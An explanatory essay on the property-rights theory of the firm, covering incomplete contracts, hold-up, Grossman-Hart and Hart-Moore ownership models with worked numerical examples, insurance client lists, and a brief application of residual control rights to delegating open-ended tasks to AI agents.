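# Residual control rights: who decides what the contract leaves open, from the theory of the firm to AI agents

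## What ownership means when a contract leaves things open

The property-rights theory of the firm is an economic theory of who should own what when people work together under agreements that cannot cover everything. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart set it out in 1986, Hart and John Moore extended it in 1990, and Hart received the Nobel prize in economics in 2016 for the line of work it began. The theory started from the question of why one firm would buy another when it could simply sign a contract with it. The answer depends on the theory's definition of owning an asset, which is having the right to decide whatever nobody has agreed in advance about it.

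Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, illustrate the definition with a publisher and a printer who sign a contract for a certain number of copies of a book. Later the publisher learns something that makes a second print run profitable, but the contract has no provision for one. Whoever owns the printing press then decides. If the printer owns it, the publisher needs the printer's agreement and will probably have to pay for it, whereas a publisher that owns the press can order the run.

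Their contract is incomplete, meaning that it does not cover every situation that may arise. Practically all contracts are incomplete, because the parties fail to foresee some events and cannot describe others clearly enough for a court to enforce. The publisher's claim to the first run is a specific right, one that the contract names and assigns. Residual control rights are the rights to decide every use of an asset that no contract or law has settled. Grossman and Hart argue that when a long list of specific rights would cost too much to write, it may be cheaper for one party to buy all the rights that are not on the list, and they define ownership as that purchase.

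The owner's right has limits. A firm may need its lender's permission to sell a machine that serves as collateral. *Incomplete Contracts and the Theory of the Firm* (Hart, 1988) gives the example of a rented house. If the tenant's friend moves in and hates the colour of the bedroom, the landlord decides whether to repaint, but if the paint starts to peel, the tenant can probably insist on repainting, because the law may give a tenant some residual rights too.

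Under this definition, ownership matters only because contracts have gaps. Hart asks what would happen if people could plan for every contingency and write it all down at no cost. They could then contract around any right that ownership confers. A separate firm could agree to take orders from its customer, and a parent company could agree to give its subsidiary no orders.

An owner seldom uses the right simply to block things. Grossman and Hart assume that once the new situation has arrived, both sides can see what is at stake and bargain over it without cost, so a worthwhile second print run goes ahead whoever owns the press. Ownership does affect how the gain is split, since a printer who can refuse will get more of it. The split matters because both sides decide beforehand what to put into the relationship, and they base that decision on the share they expect.

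### Hold-up

A relationship-specific investment is money or effort that is worth more inside one relationship than outside it, which puts whoever makes it at risk. Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978) illustrate this risk in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* with a numerical example about another printing press.

A press owner installs a press for publisher B at an agreed rate of $5,500 a day. Running the press costs $1,500 a day and the investment in it costs another $4,000, so the owner just breaks even. Once the press is in place, the next-best customer at that location, publisher C, will pay at most $3,500. Publisher B can then offer less than the agreed rate, perhaps by claiming that business is bad. The owner is still better off accepting any offer above $3,500, because the $4,000 is already spent and the press would be worth only $1,000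 a day if moved elsewhere. B can therefore cut its payment by almost $2,000 a day without losing the use of the press. If C did not exist, the owner would have to accept anything above $2,500, which is the running cost plus the press's value elsewhere, and the amount at risk would rise to $3,000 a day.

Economists call this hold-up, which means using a gap in the contract to claim part of the return on an investment the other side has already made. In this example the contract sets the price and B goes back on it, but a term that a court can enforce only slowly and at great expense allows hold-up in much the same way as a missing term. The press owner can also hold up the newspaper. A newspaper with no other press at hand loses heavily if it misses a day, so the owner can allege breakdowns or high maintenance costs and ask for more than $5,500.

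Hold-up transfers money between the parties, which matters little to anyone else, but it also causes waste because people anticipate it and try to protect themselves. Klein and colleagues expect a wary publisher to keep standby facilities that would otherwise make no sense, and both sides to avoid investments that would lock them in. They point out that newspaper publishers generally own their presses while book publishers generally do not, and suggest that this is because a book can wait for a press elsewhere in the country.

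In *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, the published version of his Nobel lecture, Hart (2017) describes a case in which nobody breaks a promise. A power plant builds next to a coal mine and signs a long contract for coal. Ten years later, the ash content of the coal turns out to matter. High-ash coal is cheaper to mine but more expensive to burn, and the contract does not rule it out. The mine's owner can demand a high price for switching to low-ash coal, since hauling coal from another mine would cost the plant a great deal. A plant owner who expects this may instead build halfway between several mines and pay more for transport every year.

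### Why a supplier should behave better as an employee

An obvious remedy is for the power plant to buy the mine. Economists call this integration, bringing assets that had separate owners under one owner. Before 1986 they had good accounts of why a firm might want it. Coase (1937), in *The Nature of the Firm*, observed that using the market is costly because people have to find out prices and negotiate a separate contract for each exchange. A firm replaces many of these contracts with one, in which the worker agrees to follow directions within certain limits. The contract fixes only the limits, and the employer decides the rest later. Klein and colleagues added the danger of hold-up. Williamson, who retells his argument in *Transaction Cost Economics* (2009), reached a similar view by looking at adaptation. A buyer may have many bidders at the start, but specific investments leave the two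 sides dependent on each other. If a large disturbance then disrupts the contract, a common boss can settle matters that two separate firms would fight over.

Grossman and Hart accepted most of this but found two things missing. The first was an explanation of why a merger should reduce the scope for opportunism, since a supplier who exploits gaps in a contract remains just as self-interested after becoming an employee. Coase's answer was authority, but Hart (1989), in *An Economist's Perspective on the Theory of the Firm*, recounts an objection from the economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz. An employer usually punishes disobedience by firing the employee, and a customer can likewise "fire" a grocer by shopping elsewhere. Grossman and Hart themselves first looked for the difference in authority, but found that this didn't distinguish ownership from ordinary supply contracts. A buyer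 whose contract lets it choose any quantity at agreed prices has authority over the quantity without owning the supplier.

Their solution was to look at things instead of people. Once a power plant's owner has bought the mine, it can dismiss the mine's manager and keep the mine, whereas before the purchase a break with the manager meant losing the mine too. The grocer's customer has no such power to exclude someone from an asset. Moore argues in *Introductory Remarks on Grossman and Hart, JPE, 1986* that calling someone an employee solves nothing, because people's skills remain their own and can be controlled only indirectly, through control of non-human assets. Buying the mine would therefore achieve little if nobody else could run it, because the manager could hold up the new owner by demanding a huge rise in salary.

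The second missing piece was an explanation of what limits a firm's size. If integration cures hold-up, firms should keep merging until one firm runs everything. Coase thought that as firms grew, their managers would make more mistakes and the cost of organising would rise. Grossman and Hart found this unconvincing, since the owner could always hire another manager. Williamson (2009) explains in *The limits of firms*, a reprinted chapter from 1985, that economies of scale do not set the limit either. If an outside supplier produces cheaply because it serves many customers, a firm that buys it can tell it to keep serving them.

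Grossman and Hart make the puzzle concrete by supposing that firm A buys firm B and keeps B's old owner on as manager of a subsidiary. A sets the price for B's goods at whatever the old contract specified and pays the manager a sum equal to the subsidiary's profit. Everything then works as before, except that A can also intervene when that would help. On this reasoning, a merger could never do harm and would sometimes do good.

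### Why an owner cannot promise to step in only when it helps

Williamson calls the last part of the recipe selective intervention, and his Nobel lecture breaks it into four promises. The buyer promises that the supplier's division will keep its net earnings. The division's manager promises to take due care of equipment the buyer now owns. The buyer also promises to give orders only when they bring a net gain, and to report and share that gain honestly. None of these promises is self-enforcing. The buyer controls the accounts and can shift profit away from the division through depreciation charges and internal prices. Careless use of equipment shows up late and is hard to prove. A buyer who wants to interfere can misdescribe the circumstances to justify it, and can then understate the resulting gain.

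Grossman and Hart reach the same conclusion with a shorter argument that does not rely on dishonest bookkeeping. Residual control rights are by definition the powers that nobody could specify beforehand. A binding promise to use them only in the right cases would have to list those cases. If the parties could list them, they could have put those decisions in the contract and would not have needed to buy the residual rights. So the owner of A gets the power to intervene in B whenever it suits A, and B's manager knows this.

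In practice, an owner might still hold back to protect its reputation. Grossman and Hart mention reputation only in a footnote, where they reason that it would support informal promises between separate firms as well as inside one firm, and so gives no clear reason to prefer either. That seems fair, but it means their argument is about promises a court could enforce, and is weaker wherever the parties expect to deal with each other for a long time.

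Suppose, in Hart's coal example, that the mine's manager thinks of a better way to run it. If she owned the mine independently, she could use the idea and keep the benefit. As an employee she needs permission, and the plant's owner can ask for a share of the gain in return. Expecting that, she has less reason to look for such ideas. The same transfer of control that makes the plant willing to build next door therefore discourages her. Moore regards this link between the benefit and the cost as the distinctive step in the 1986 paper. Earlier writers had attributed the benefits of integration to less opportunism, and its costs to separate causes such as bureaucracy or overstretched managers.

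Whether the plant should own the mine then depends on whose investment matters more. The mine's manager could also buy the plant, which would have a different result, although people call both arrangements mergers in everyday speech.

### Control, profit and pay

Receiving a company's profit does not necessarily make someone its owner, though people often think it does. Economists call the profit or loss left after all agreed payments residual income. It frequently goes to the holder of residual control, but not always. In Hart's 1988 example, the chief executive of General Motors has an income that rises and falls with the company's results, but this does not make him a significant owner. Hart objects to defining ownership by income because profit-sharing is common, so most assets would count as jointly owned. He considers that too vague to be useful and inconsistent with what we see.

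Grossman and Hart judge how integrated a firm is by what it owns, not by how it pays people or what job titles it gives them. In the eighteenth century, much of shoe manufacturing moved from workers' homes, where they had sewn the upper and lower halves of the shoe together, to factories, where they used the factory owner's machines. A worker might earn a fixed amount per piece in both places, but Grossman and Hart count the factory as the more integrated firm because it owns more of the machines. They also consider an insurance company that owns its salespeople's client lists and other important tools equally integrated whether it calls the salespeople employees or independent agents.

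A right to income is worth less if someone else can make decisions that reduce that income. Hart's 1988 article illustrates this with a simple example, a machine that needs one operator. An outsider could own the machine and pay the operator a salary equal to its entire profit. But some uses of the machine are too complicated to put in the contract, and the owner decides those. Hart supposes that the owner can use that freedom to skim off part of the return. The operator foresees this and puts in less effort than if the machine were the operator's own.

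### An instruction to grow sales

The same kind of gap appears when someone gives work to an AI agent, an AI system that takes actions through software. Suppose a small retailer tells one to "grow sales". A wholesaler then offers a discount on an order three times the usual size. A competitor cuts its prices. An advertising service offers better results in exchange for the customer list. With more rented computing power, the agent could test many more versions of each advertisement. The retailer's instruction covers none of this. Any response would use something that belongs to someone: the shop's account, its money, or the computers the work runs on.

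Three parties have some control over those assets. The retailer is the deployer, the person or organisation that sets the AI agent to work and whose accounts and money it uses. The provider is the company that supplies the agent and can change what it will and will not do. The platform is the service that holds the account, such as an online marketplace, a bank or a cloud host, and it may refuse automated use altogether. In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) apply the 1986 theory to these parties and ask who should hold residual control over whether an account holder must act by hand or may use an AI agent.

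Grossman and Hart briefly draw a related distinction between employees and contractors at the end of their paper. An employer usually keeps the right to fill in the details of a job as it goes along, while a contractor gets a detailed specification and decides whatever it omits. An AI agent can work under either arrangement. "Write twenty product descriptions by Friday" is a bounded deliverable, a task with a stated end product and a finish, so it leaves the agent fairly little to decide. "Grow sales" is an open-ended mandate, an instruction to keep improving some result, and it leaves nearly everything to the agent. The retailer may intend to fill in the details, as an employer would, but if the wholesaler's offer arrives while the retailer is asleep, the agent will fill them in instead.

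Someone therefore has to choose which party decides on uses that nobody wrote down. That choice is separate for the account and its credentials (the passwords, keys and tokens that let their holder act in it), for the budget and for the computing power. The deployer also has to choose the AI agent's scope, the set of actions it may take without asking. The retailer, for example, has to decide whether the AI agent may place the triple order on its own, and who can stop it.

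## Choosing an owner when two parties invest

The power plant and the coal mine can stay under separate owners, the plant can buy the mine, or the mine can buy the plant. In their 1986 model, Grossman and Hart rank these three arrangements by the total gain to both sides. They ignore a fourth, in which each manager owns the other's firm, because it would probably do worse than separate ownership.

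### The order of events

Two managers each run one firm and receive everything it earns. They first sign a contract that assigns the assets to owners and sets a payment from one manager to the other. Each then decides separately how much to invest. The managers can see each other's investments, but a court cannot check them. The situation then becomes clear (for example, the ash content of the coal turns out to matter). Before any owner uses the right to decide, the managers renegotiate. They agree on the use of the assets that gives the largest total earnings, and each take half of the gain from agreeing.

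The gain from agreeing is the total with a deal minus the total without one. Each manager gets half of that gain plus his or her disagreement payoff, which is what he or she would have had without a deal. In this model, ownership raises the owner's disagreement payoff but doesn't change the even split of the gain. If the talks fail, the manager of a plant that owns the mine can order low-ash coal, and the manager of a mine that owns the plant can order changes to the boiler so that it burns high-ash coal.

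The model depends on there being investments that no contract can cover, which ownership has to protect instead. Hart points out that the plant's location is easy to write into a contract, so the mine could pay the plant in advance to build next door, to compensate it for the later hold-up. It is much harder to write down whether the plant will install a boiler that burns this particular mine's coal efficiently, or how much effort the mine's manager will put into finding better methods.

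The uses of the assets must also be uncontractible, since ownership matters only where the contract has gaps. The managers' benefits must be uncontractible as well, because a contract that could transfer one manager's benefits to the other would remove the conflict between them. Grossman and Hart therefore treat those benefits as private, such as perks or an easier job that never appear in the accounts. They concede that it is "very strong" to assume that nothing is contractible, since a buyer and a seller can surely at least agree on a quantity. They are confident that some version of their results would hold without that assumption, but they do not prove it. Whether a cleverer contract could achieve the same results as ownership later became a separate dispute.

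### Half the weight on a breakdown

Write B₁ for the first manager's benefit after subtracting the cost of investing. It depends on the investment, a₁, and on how well the use of the assets suits the first firm, φ₁. Let φ₁* stand for how well the agreed use suits it, and φ̂₁ for how well it would be suited by the use that follows if talks fail. The first manager's payoff, leaving aside the payment in the original contract, is then:

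B₁(a₁, φ̂₁) + ½ × (total with a deal − total without a deal)

The total with a deal contains B₁(a₁, φ₁*), and the total without one contains B₁(a₁, φ̂₁). Subtracting half of the latter from the whole of it leaves half. The part of the payoff that depends on the first manager's own investment is therefore:

½ B₁(a₁, φ̂₁) + ½ B₁(a₁, φ₁*)

The manager keeps investing until a little more would add nothing to this sum. Economists call that the first-order condition:

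½ ∂B₁/∂a₁(a₁, φ̂₁) + ½ ∂B₁/∂a₁(a₁, φ₁*) = 0

The two ∂B₁/∂a₁ terms are the net returns on a small extra investment, the first if talks fail and the second if they succeed. (The agreed use may shift slightly as the investment changes, but it already gives the largest total, so a small shift makes no difference.) To maximize the two managers' combined gain, the first manager would have to consider only the return under the agreed use and invest until ∂B₁/∂a₁(a₁, φ₁*) = 0.

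Negotiations never fail in this model, but each manager still gives half the weight to the no-deal outcome when deciding how much to invest, because a better fallback brings a better price. This causes all the waste in the model. The best owner is therefore the one who, if negotiations failed, would use the assets in a way that keeps the returns on investing close to what they are under a deal.

### When one arrangement comes close to perfect

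Grossman and Hart use this condition to prove their Proposition 1, which covers situations where the answer is nearly clear-cut.

- **Part A.** Each firm's benefit depends mainly on how its own assets are used. Separate ownership is then close to the best possible outcome, and control by either firm generally is not.
- **Part B.** The second firm is hardly affected by how anyone uses either set of assets. The first firm should then control both.
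- **Part C.** The first firm is the one that is hardly affected, so the second should control both.

The proof of Part A considers what would happen if talks between two separate owners failed. Each would run its own firm to suit itself, and because this barely affects the other firm, they would have agreed to the same decisions. The two halves of the first-order condition then coincide, and both managers invest the right amount. Suppose instead that the plant has bought the mine. If talks failed, the plant's manager would run the mine to benefit the plant, even if the benefit were slight and the harm to the mine great. The mine's manager gives this prospect half the weight when deciding what to invest, and so invests the wrong amount. Part B holds because the second firm has so little at stake that the first firm, choosing for itself, chooses almost what both would have agreed on.

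A firm that hardly cares how an asset is used shouldn't control it, because it would gain little from control and the other side would invest less well. Grossman and Hart apply this to a manager who has time to run both firms alone without loss of efficiency. The other manager then contributes almost nothing, so the first should own both.

The proposition identifies the best ownership arrangement but not how much is lost under a worse one, and the loss can be zero. Suppose the mine's manager can install a pump that saves the same amount whichever seam the miners dig. Control over the seams then has no effect on the return from the pump, so the manager will buy the right pump whoever the owner is. Ownership matters only if the way the asset is used changes the return on additional investment.

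Ownership also achieves less when the same person makes the important decisions no matter who owns the asset, as with a mine that only its manager can run. In Grossman and Hart's example, a client who buys a one-lawyer firm may be no better able to get a special service from the lawyer than before.

### Too much investment by the controlling firm

In most relationships both sides care about how the assets are used, so every arrangement distorts something. To compare the distortions, Grossman and Hart assume that an extra unit of investment yields more when the firm is doing well overall, that returns to investment diminish, and that the best use of the assets doesn't depend on how much each side invested. The last assumption is strong, and they make it to keep the analysis simple.

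Suppose the plant owns the mine. If talks failed, the plant's manager could insist on the purest coal in the ground, however expensive it was to dig. An elaborate boiler designed for very pure coal would then earn more than it will with the coal the two sides actually agree on. The plant's manager gives the failed-talks outcome half the weight when deciding how much to invest, and so spends too much on the boiler. The mine manager's investment would earn less if talks failed, so that manager puts too little into the mine. If the mine owned the plant, the mine's manager would overinvest and the plant's manager would underinvest.

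Under separate ownership, a breakdown would probably be bad for both firms, because each would ignore the other's interests. Both managers then invest too little, though each is likely to invest more than if the other firm controlled everything. Grossman and Hart conclude that separate ownership is best when both investments matter, since two moderate investments are better than one very high and one very low. Control by one firm is best when its investment matters much more than the other's, provided that overinvesting under control does less harm than underinvesting without it.

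That proviso makes the theory less tidy than many summaries suggest. Even if the mine's investment made no difference, separate ownership could be better than the plant owning the mine, because the plant might overinvest badly as owner. Grossman and Hart attribute this overinvestment to their assumption that each manager's benefits are private. In a variant of their model, an owner can dismiss the other manager, hire an equally skilled replacement and collect the other firm's benefit as well. The owner then takes both firms' benefits into account and no longer overinvests. If the dismissed manager's investment was unimportant, control by the owner gives the best possible outcome.

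### An example with numbers

Hart simplified the model in his 1995 book *Firms, Contracts and Financial Structure*, and most later work uses the simpler form. In it, an investment always has a higher marginal return inside the relationship than outside it, however many assets the investor owns, so everyone underinvests and ownership affects only how much. *Moral Hazard and the Property Rights Approach* (Schmitz 2019) sets out the standard results for a case with one investor. In that case, the investor's incentive is never stronger when the other party owns the assets.

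In an invented example, with all amounts in thousands of dollars, an investment of i yields 20√i if the two parties work together. An investment of 25 yields 100, and one of 100 yields 200. If talks fail, the investor keeps only a share θ of the yield. This share is 0 if the investor owns neither of the two assets, 0.5 if the investor owns one and 0.8 if the investor owns both.

The investor gets the fallback plus half of what a deal adds to it:

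θ × 20√i + ½ × (20√i − θ × 20√i) = 10(1 + θ)√i

Subtracting the cost gives 10(1 + θ)√i − i. An extra dollar of investment raises the first term by 5(1 + θ)/√i and costs one dollar, so the investor stops when 5(1 + θ)/√i = 1. Then √i = 5(1 + θ) and i = 25(1 + θ)².

The two parties' combined net gain is the full yield minus the cost, 20√i − i. Substituting the investor's choice of i gives 100(1 + θ) − 25(1 + θ)².

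| Assets the investor owns | Share kept if talks fail (θ) | Investment | Yield | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 25 | 100 | 75 |
| One | 0.5 | 56.25 | 150 | 93.75 |
| Both | 0.8 | 81 | 180 | 99 |

An investor who received the entire yield would invest 100 and produce a net gain of 100. An investor who owns both assets invests less and produces a smaller gain, because the other party is still needed for the last fifth of the yield and takes half of that fifth. If nobody else's investment matters, the investor should own both assets.

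Now suppose the other party also makes an investment, e, with the same cost, yield and shares. Neither party's choice changes, because one party's investment doesn't affect what the other can earn by investing more. With one asset each, the net gain is 93.75 + 93.75 = 187.5. If one party owns both, it is 99 + 75 = 174. Separate ownership produces a larger net gain because a first asset adds 18.75 to the gain from a party's investment, while a second adds only 5.25.

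The answer changes if the second party's investment yields only 4√e. That party gets 2(1 + θ)√e − e and invests until (1 + θ)/√e = 1, so e = (1 + θ)². The investment's net gain is 4(1 + θ) − (1 + θ)², or 3 if the second party owns no asset and 3.75 if it owns one. Separate ownership now gives a total of 93.75 + 3.75 = 97.5, while giving the first party both assets yields 99 + 3 = 102. (Giving the second party both would yield about 79.) With these shares, the first party should own both assets whenever the second party's investment yields less than roughly 10.6√e, a little over half the first party's yield.

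In the example of two equally productive investors, the parties would keep the better arrangement, in which each owns one asset and nets 93.75. Each would like to own both assets, because an owner gets a larger share of the total as well as affecting its size. But if the first party took over the second asset, the yields would be 180 and 100, a total of 280. The first party's fallback would be 0.8 × 180 = 144 and the second's would be zero, which leaves 136 to split. After the cost of investing, the first party would net 144 + 68 − 81 = 131 and the second 68 − 25 = 43. The buyer would gain 37.25 and the seller would lose 50.75, so no price for the asset could satisfy both.

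When the second party's yield is only 4√e, the buyer gains 25.25 and the seller loses 20.75 by the same calculation. Any price between those figures leaves both better off, so the asset changes hands. The payment in the original contract exists to make this transfer possible, but the buyer must have enough money to pay it.

#### Where the answer depends on the bargaining

Grossman and Hart assumed an equal split of the gain for convenience and expected their results to hold for many other divisions. But an unequal split can change who should own the assets. Schmitz (2012) found that the less productive investor may be the better owner if that investor has little bargaining power.

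The example shows why if we change it so that the first party takes 90% of whatever a deal adds and the second party is somewhat less productive, with a yield of 16√e. The first party then invests nearly the right amount even without assets, because it will get most of what the deal adds. The second has almost no reason to invest unless it has a good fallback. The net gain is about 161 if the second party owns both assets, 151 if each owns one, and only 112 if the first owns both.

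In the standard model, ownership has no effect if an investment is worthless outside the relationship. In the example, θ would then be zero for every owner, so the investor would always put in 25. Such an investment is the most exposed to hold-up, but owning an asset protects an investor only if the asset makes the investment worth something after a breakdown.

Schmitz shows that even this result depends on there being no incentive problem after the bargaining. In his example, a researcher with no money does basic research, bargains with a drug company, and then develops the product with effort the company cannot check. If the company owns the assets and makes the offer, it has to promise the researcher a reward for success large enough to motivate that effort, and the researcher gets more when the research is more promising. If the researcher owns the assets, the company only has to match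 what the researcher could get without a deal, which may barely improve with better research. Company ownership can therefore lead to more research, even though only the researcher invests.

### Who owns an insurance agent's client list

Grossman and Hart applied their theory to American insurance, where the asset is a list of policyholders. Insurers known as direct writers sell mainly through employees or exclusive agents, and the insurer owns the list. An agent who leaves cannot take the clients, and the company may keep selling to them. Other insurers use independent agents, who own their lists. An independent agent can move a client to a competing insurer, and a company that stops working with the agent has no right to approach the agent's clients.

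There is only one asset, so separate ownership is not an option, and either the company or the agent must control it. Both invest. The agent can carefully fit a policy to the client's needs and handle claims quickly, which makes the client more likely to renew. The company can advertise, train agents and develop products.

Nobody can verify an agent's care, so the company has to reward it through commissions. A commission paid only on the first sale would encourage agents to sign up anyone, including people who will soon leave. The company therefore pays the agent less than the cost of acquiring a client on the first sale, and more than the cost of serving the client at each renewal. An agent who has done good work recovers the initial loss over several years.

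If the company owns the client list, the agent is exposed. The company might no longer want to insure cars in some region, and so raise its prices or let its service decline there. The clients then leave, and the agent loses the renewal commissions. No contract could specify every way a company might fail to keep its products competitive. An agent who owns the list can move the clients to a better insurer and keep earning from them.

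If the agent owns the list, the company is exposed in turn. It needs the agent's permission to offer a new kind of policy to the agent's clients. The agent may also switch clients to another insurer simply because that pays better. The company expects this, so it spends less on building the list.

Grossman and Hart predict that agents will own the client list where renewal is uncertain and depends on what the agent does, and that companies will own it where renewal is more or less assured. Whole life insurance belongs in the second group, since people who fall ill may be unable to get cover elsewhere and tend to stay with their insurer. Grossman and Hart also note that poor handling of claims by the agent is not why clients drop a life policy.

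The figures fit this. Agents who owned the list generated about 65% of premiums in property and casualty insurance, which covers things such as cars, homes and businesses, and about 12% in life insurance. Within life insurance, 46.2% of agents reported frequently placing term policies, which last a few years and then need renewing, with companies that use independent brokers. The share was 19.4% for whole life policies. It was highest, at 55.9%, for substandard insurance, where agents must work hard to find an insurer that suits the client.

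The property and casualty figure has hardly moved since. Independent agents placed 62% of American premiums in 2025, including 87.7% in commercial insurance and 39.5% in personal insurance, according to their trade association's *Big ‘I’ Releases 2026 Market Share Report* (2026). In life insurance, independent distribution brought in six of every ten dollars of new premium in 2024, up from half in 2019, according to a survey by the industry research body LIMRA reported in BenefitsPRO (2025). The old 12% was the share of premiums that brokers wrote in 1977, so the two life insurance figures don't measure quite the same thing, and an independent seller may not own the client list. But if most of these sellers do, the contrast that Grossman and Hart set out to explain has largely disappeared, and their theory could account for that only if the way life policies are sold or renewed had changed.

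#### A rival explanation

These figures show that list ownership varies with the type of insurance, but not that protecting investments is the reason. Nobody measured how much an agent's care affected renewals, which Grossman and Hart inferred from the nature of each product, or observed whether agents' effort changed when a list changed owners. Car insurance, life insurance and surety bonds also differ in many other ways that might explain who owns the list. Grossman and Hart say that they interpret their model "with considerable latitude" because real commissions are contractible and the model does not include contractible commissions.

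Marvel's *Exclusive Dealing* (1982) had already explained the same industry through advertising. An insurer that advertises brings customers to the agent's door. An agent who also sells for other companies could steer those customers to an insurer that doesn't advertise and can therefore afford a higher commission. To prevent this, the advertiser requires its agents to sell for nobody else. Maloney's lecture notes, also titled *Exclusive Dealing* (1999), describe how Marvel applied the idea to a maker of dress patterns. The firm paid to develop fashionable designs, and other makers copied them. Department stores had an incentive to push the copies because the profit margin was higher.

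Marvel found that independent agents had a larger share of the market in lines of insurance where agents themselves spent more on acquiring clients. Grossman and Hart count this as support for their view, since the agent's incentives seem to matter most in those lines. Independent agents had 47% of the market for private car liability insurance and 96% for surety bonds.

Grossman and Hart also doubt that Marvel's mechanism would work. If a company's advertisements describe the merits of its own policies, it is hard to see why customers would let an agent switch them to another company, except through a kind of bait and switch. If the advertisements persuade people that they need insurance in general, an exclusive agent doesn't protect the company, because customers can find a cheaper one in the Yellow Pages. Marvel had evidence that companies with exclusive agents advertise more, but Grossman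 and Hart would expect that too, since a company that can count on selling more policies to each customer will spend more to win one.

Their other objection is that Marvel's account gives renewals no role. An insurer can own the renewals without forbidding its agents to sell for others, and people in the industry regarded ownership of the renewals as more important than exclusivity. *Expense Ratios Across Insurance Distribution Systems*, a later study of the costs of the two systems, likewise treats the agent's ownership of the customer list as the main difference between them. Marvel's account also doesn't explain why life insurers used exclusive agents so much more than property insurers did.

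This reply is more convincing about what needs explaining than about why companies keep the list. Most of the evidence fits both accounts, and Grossman and Hart accept that a modified version of Marvel's argument could supplement theirs. For example, a company might advertise the quality of its agents and use exclusive contracts to recover the advertising cost from them.

Regan and Tennyson (1996), in *Agent Discretion and the Choice of Insurance Marketing System*, offer another explanation. They argue that independent agents do best where an insurer needs the agent's knowledge to match a risk with the right cover, and that exclusive agents do best where customers are easy to sort. That would also explain why independent agents have a large share of commercial insurance. Joong, Mayers and Smith, in *On the Choice of Insurance Distribution Systems*, are closer to the 1986 reasoning, arguing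 that independent agents help to restrain an insurer that might take advantage of its policyholders. Telling these explanations apart would require data on what agents and companies invest, or cases in which ownership changed for an unrelated reason.

### The method in steps

Someone choosing an owner for two parties' assets can apply the model as follows:

1. List the assets that the joint work needs, and the decisions about them that the contract leaves open.
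2. List what each party could invest, and set aside anything that a contract can require or pay for directly.
3. For each way of assigning the assets, work out what each party would have if talks failed, and how much that would rise if the party invested more.
4. Estimate what each party would invest, giving equal weight to the return under a deal and the return after a breakdown. Change the weights if one side is much the stronger bargainer.
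5. Add up both parties' yields, subtract both costs, and choose the assignment with the largest total. Check whether the controlling party would overinvest.
6. Set a price for any asset that changes hands, so that both sides prefer the new arrangement to the old one.

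## Choosing owners when there are several people and assets

The 1986 model includes only two managers. A real mine also employs engineers and drivers, who own none of the equipment they use but still decide how much to learn about it. In *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, Hart and Moore (1990) extended the theory to any number of people and assets so they could study how a change of owner affects employees as well as managers.

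### The right to exclude

Hart and Moore also narrowed the meaning of ownership. In Grossman and Hart's model, the owner could decide every use of the asset that the contract left open, but in Hart and Moore's 1990 model, the owner's only right is to exclude other people from the asset. The owner of a machine decides who may work on it, and the owner of an insurer's client list decides who may see it.

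This one right is enough to distinguish an employer from a customer. A plant owner who has bought the mine can dismiss its manager or any single worker and keep the rest. A customer who dislikes one worker's performance can only stop dealing with the whole supplier.

An owner's power to exclude people from an asset affects what workers choose to learn. A worker who learns a skill today hopes to earn more from it later, but no contract settles how much. If the skill is useless without a certain machine, the worker must bargain with whoever controls access to it, and so has a reason to learn skills that person values.

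In a 1989 article, Hart imagines a worker at Fisher Body, which made car bodies for General Motors (GM). The worker could learn to make better bodies, an improvement that only GM values. If Fisher owns the factory, the worker needs Fisher for access, and Fisher needs GM to pay for the improvement. Three parties share the gain, so the worker might get a third. If GM owns the factory, the worker bargains with GM alone and might get half. Suppose instead that the skill lowers costs for Fisher's present managers, whoever the customer is. GM's ownership would then add a party to the bargaining, so the worker would have more reason to learn it if Fisher owned the factory.

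Hart and Moore use this to answer Alchian and Demsetz's point about "firing" a grocer. A store manager will follow a person's wishes more closely if that person employs him than if they only shop there, because an employer controls the assets he expects to work with. In the model, he works out what the owner would like and does it without instructions, which Hart and Moore admit is a simplification.

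### The chef, the skipper and the tycoon

Hart and Moore's main example is a luxury yacht on which a chef and a skipper can provide gourmet cruises for a tycoon. The chef must first learn a particular cuisine, which costs him 100. The cruises are then worth 240 to the tycoon and nothing to anyone else, since nobody else can afford to fly to these waters. No other yacht sails nearby, so the chef can't use the skill elsewhere. The skipper is easy to replace. Writing a contract in advance would cost too much, so the parties divide the 240 after the chef has trained, and everyone whose agreement is necessary gets an equal share.

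The training is worth its cost, but the chef will not train if the skipper owns the yacht. He would need the skipper's permission to work on it and the tycoon as a customer, so he would get only a third of 240, or 80, which is less than the training costs. If the tycoon owns the yacht, the chef and the tycoon can hire another skipper. The chef then needs only the tycoon's agreement, so he gets 120 and trains. He would also get 120 if he owned the yacht himself.

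Now suppose that the skipper can invest as well. He can spend 100 learning the history of the local islands and plan a better itinerary, which adds another 240. If the chef owns the yacht, the skipper must share this gain with both the chef and the tycoon, so he gets only 80 and does not invest. If the skipper owns it, the chef does not train, for the same reason. If the tycoon owns it, the chef and the skipper each get 120, and both invest. The tycoon should therefore own the yacht, even though he invests nothing, because the net gain is then 480 − 200 = 280, against 140 under either of the other owners.

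A further variation divides the yacht into a galley and a hull, each useless without the other. Other customers can now use the yacht too, so the chef and the skipper no longer depend on the tycoon. The tycoon also makes an investment by deciding how much entertaining to arrange in the coming year. Each person's investment adds 240, and the table shows how much of it the investor would keep.

| Who owns the yacht | Chef keeps | Skipper keeps | Tycoon keeps |
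|---|---|---|---|
| Chef owns the galley, skipper owns the hull | 120 | 120 | 80 |
| Chef owns both | 240 | 120 | 120 |
| Skipper owns both | 120 | 240 | 120 |

When the chef owns only the galley, he has to agree with the skipper before either of them can sail. If he owns the hull too, he can collect the full 240 without bargaining with anyone. The skipper loses nothing, because he needed the chef's agreement anyway. The tycoon gains because he deals with one owner instead of two. If each investment cost 100, the tycoon would invest only when one person owned the whole yacht.

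### Dividing the gain by the Shapley value

Equal shares make sense when a group can produce either the whole gain or nothing. Often, though, some of the people could produce part of the gain without the others. Hart and Moore therefore use the Shapley value, a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953. It gives each person the average of what he or she would add to the groups that the others might form. MathWorld's *Shapley Value* gives the formula for n people:

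share of person i = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every group S that does not include person i. Each group has |S| members and could produce v(S) on its own. The first bracket is the probability that exactly the members of S would stand ahead of person i if everyone lined up in random order. Ownership affects the sum through v(S), because a group can use only the assets its members control.

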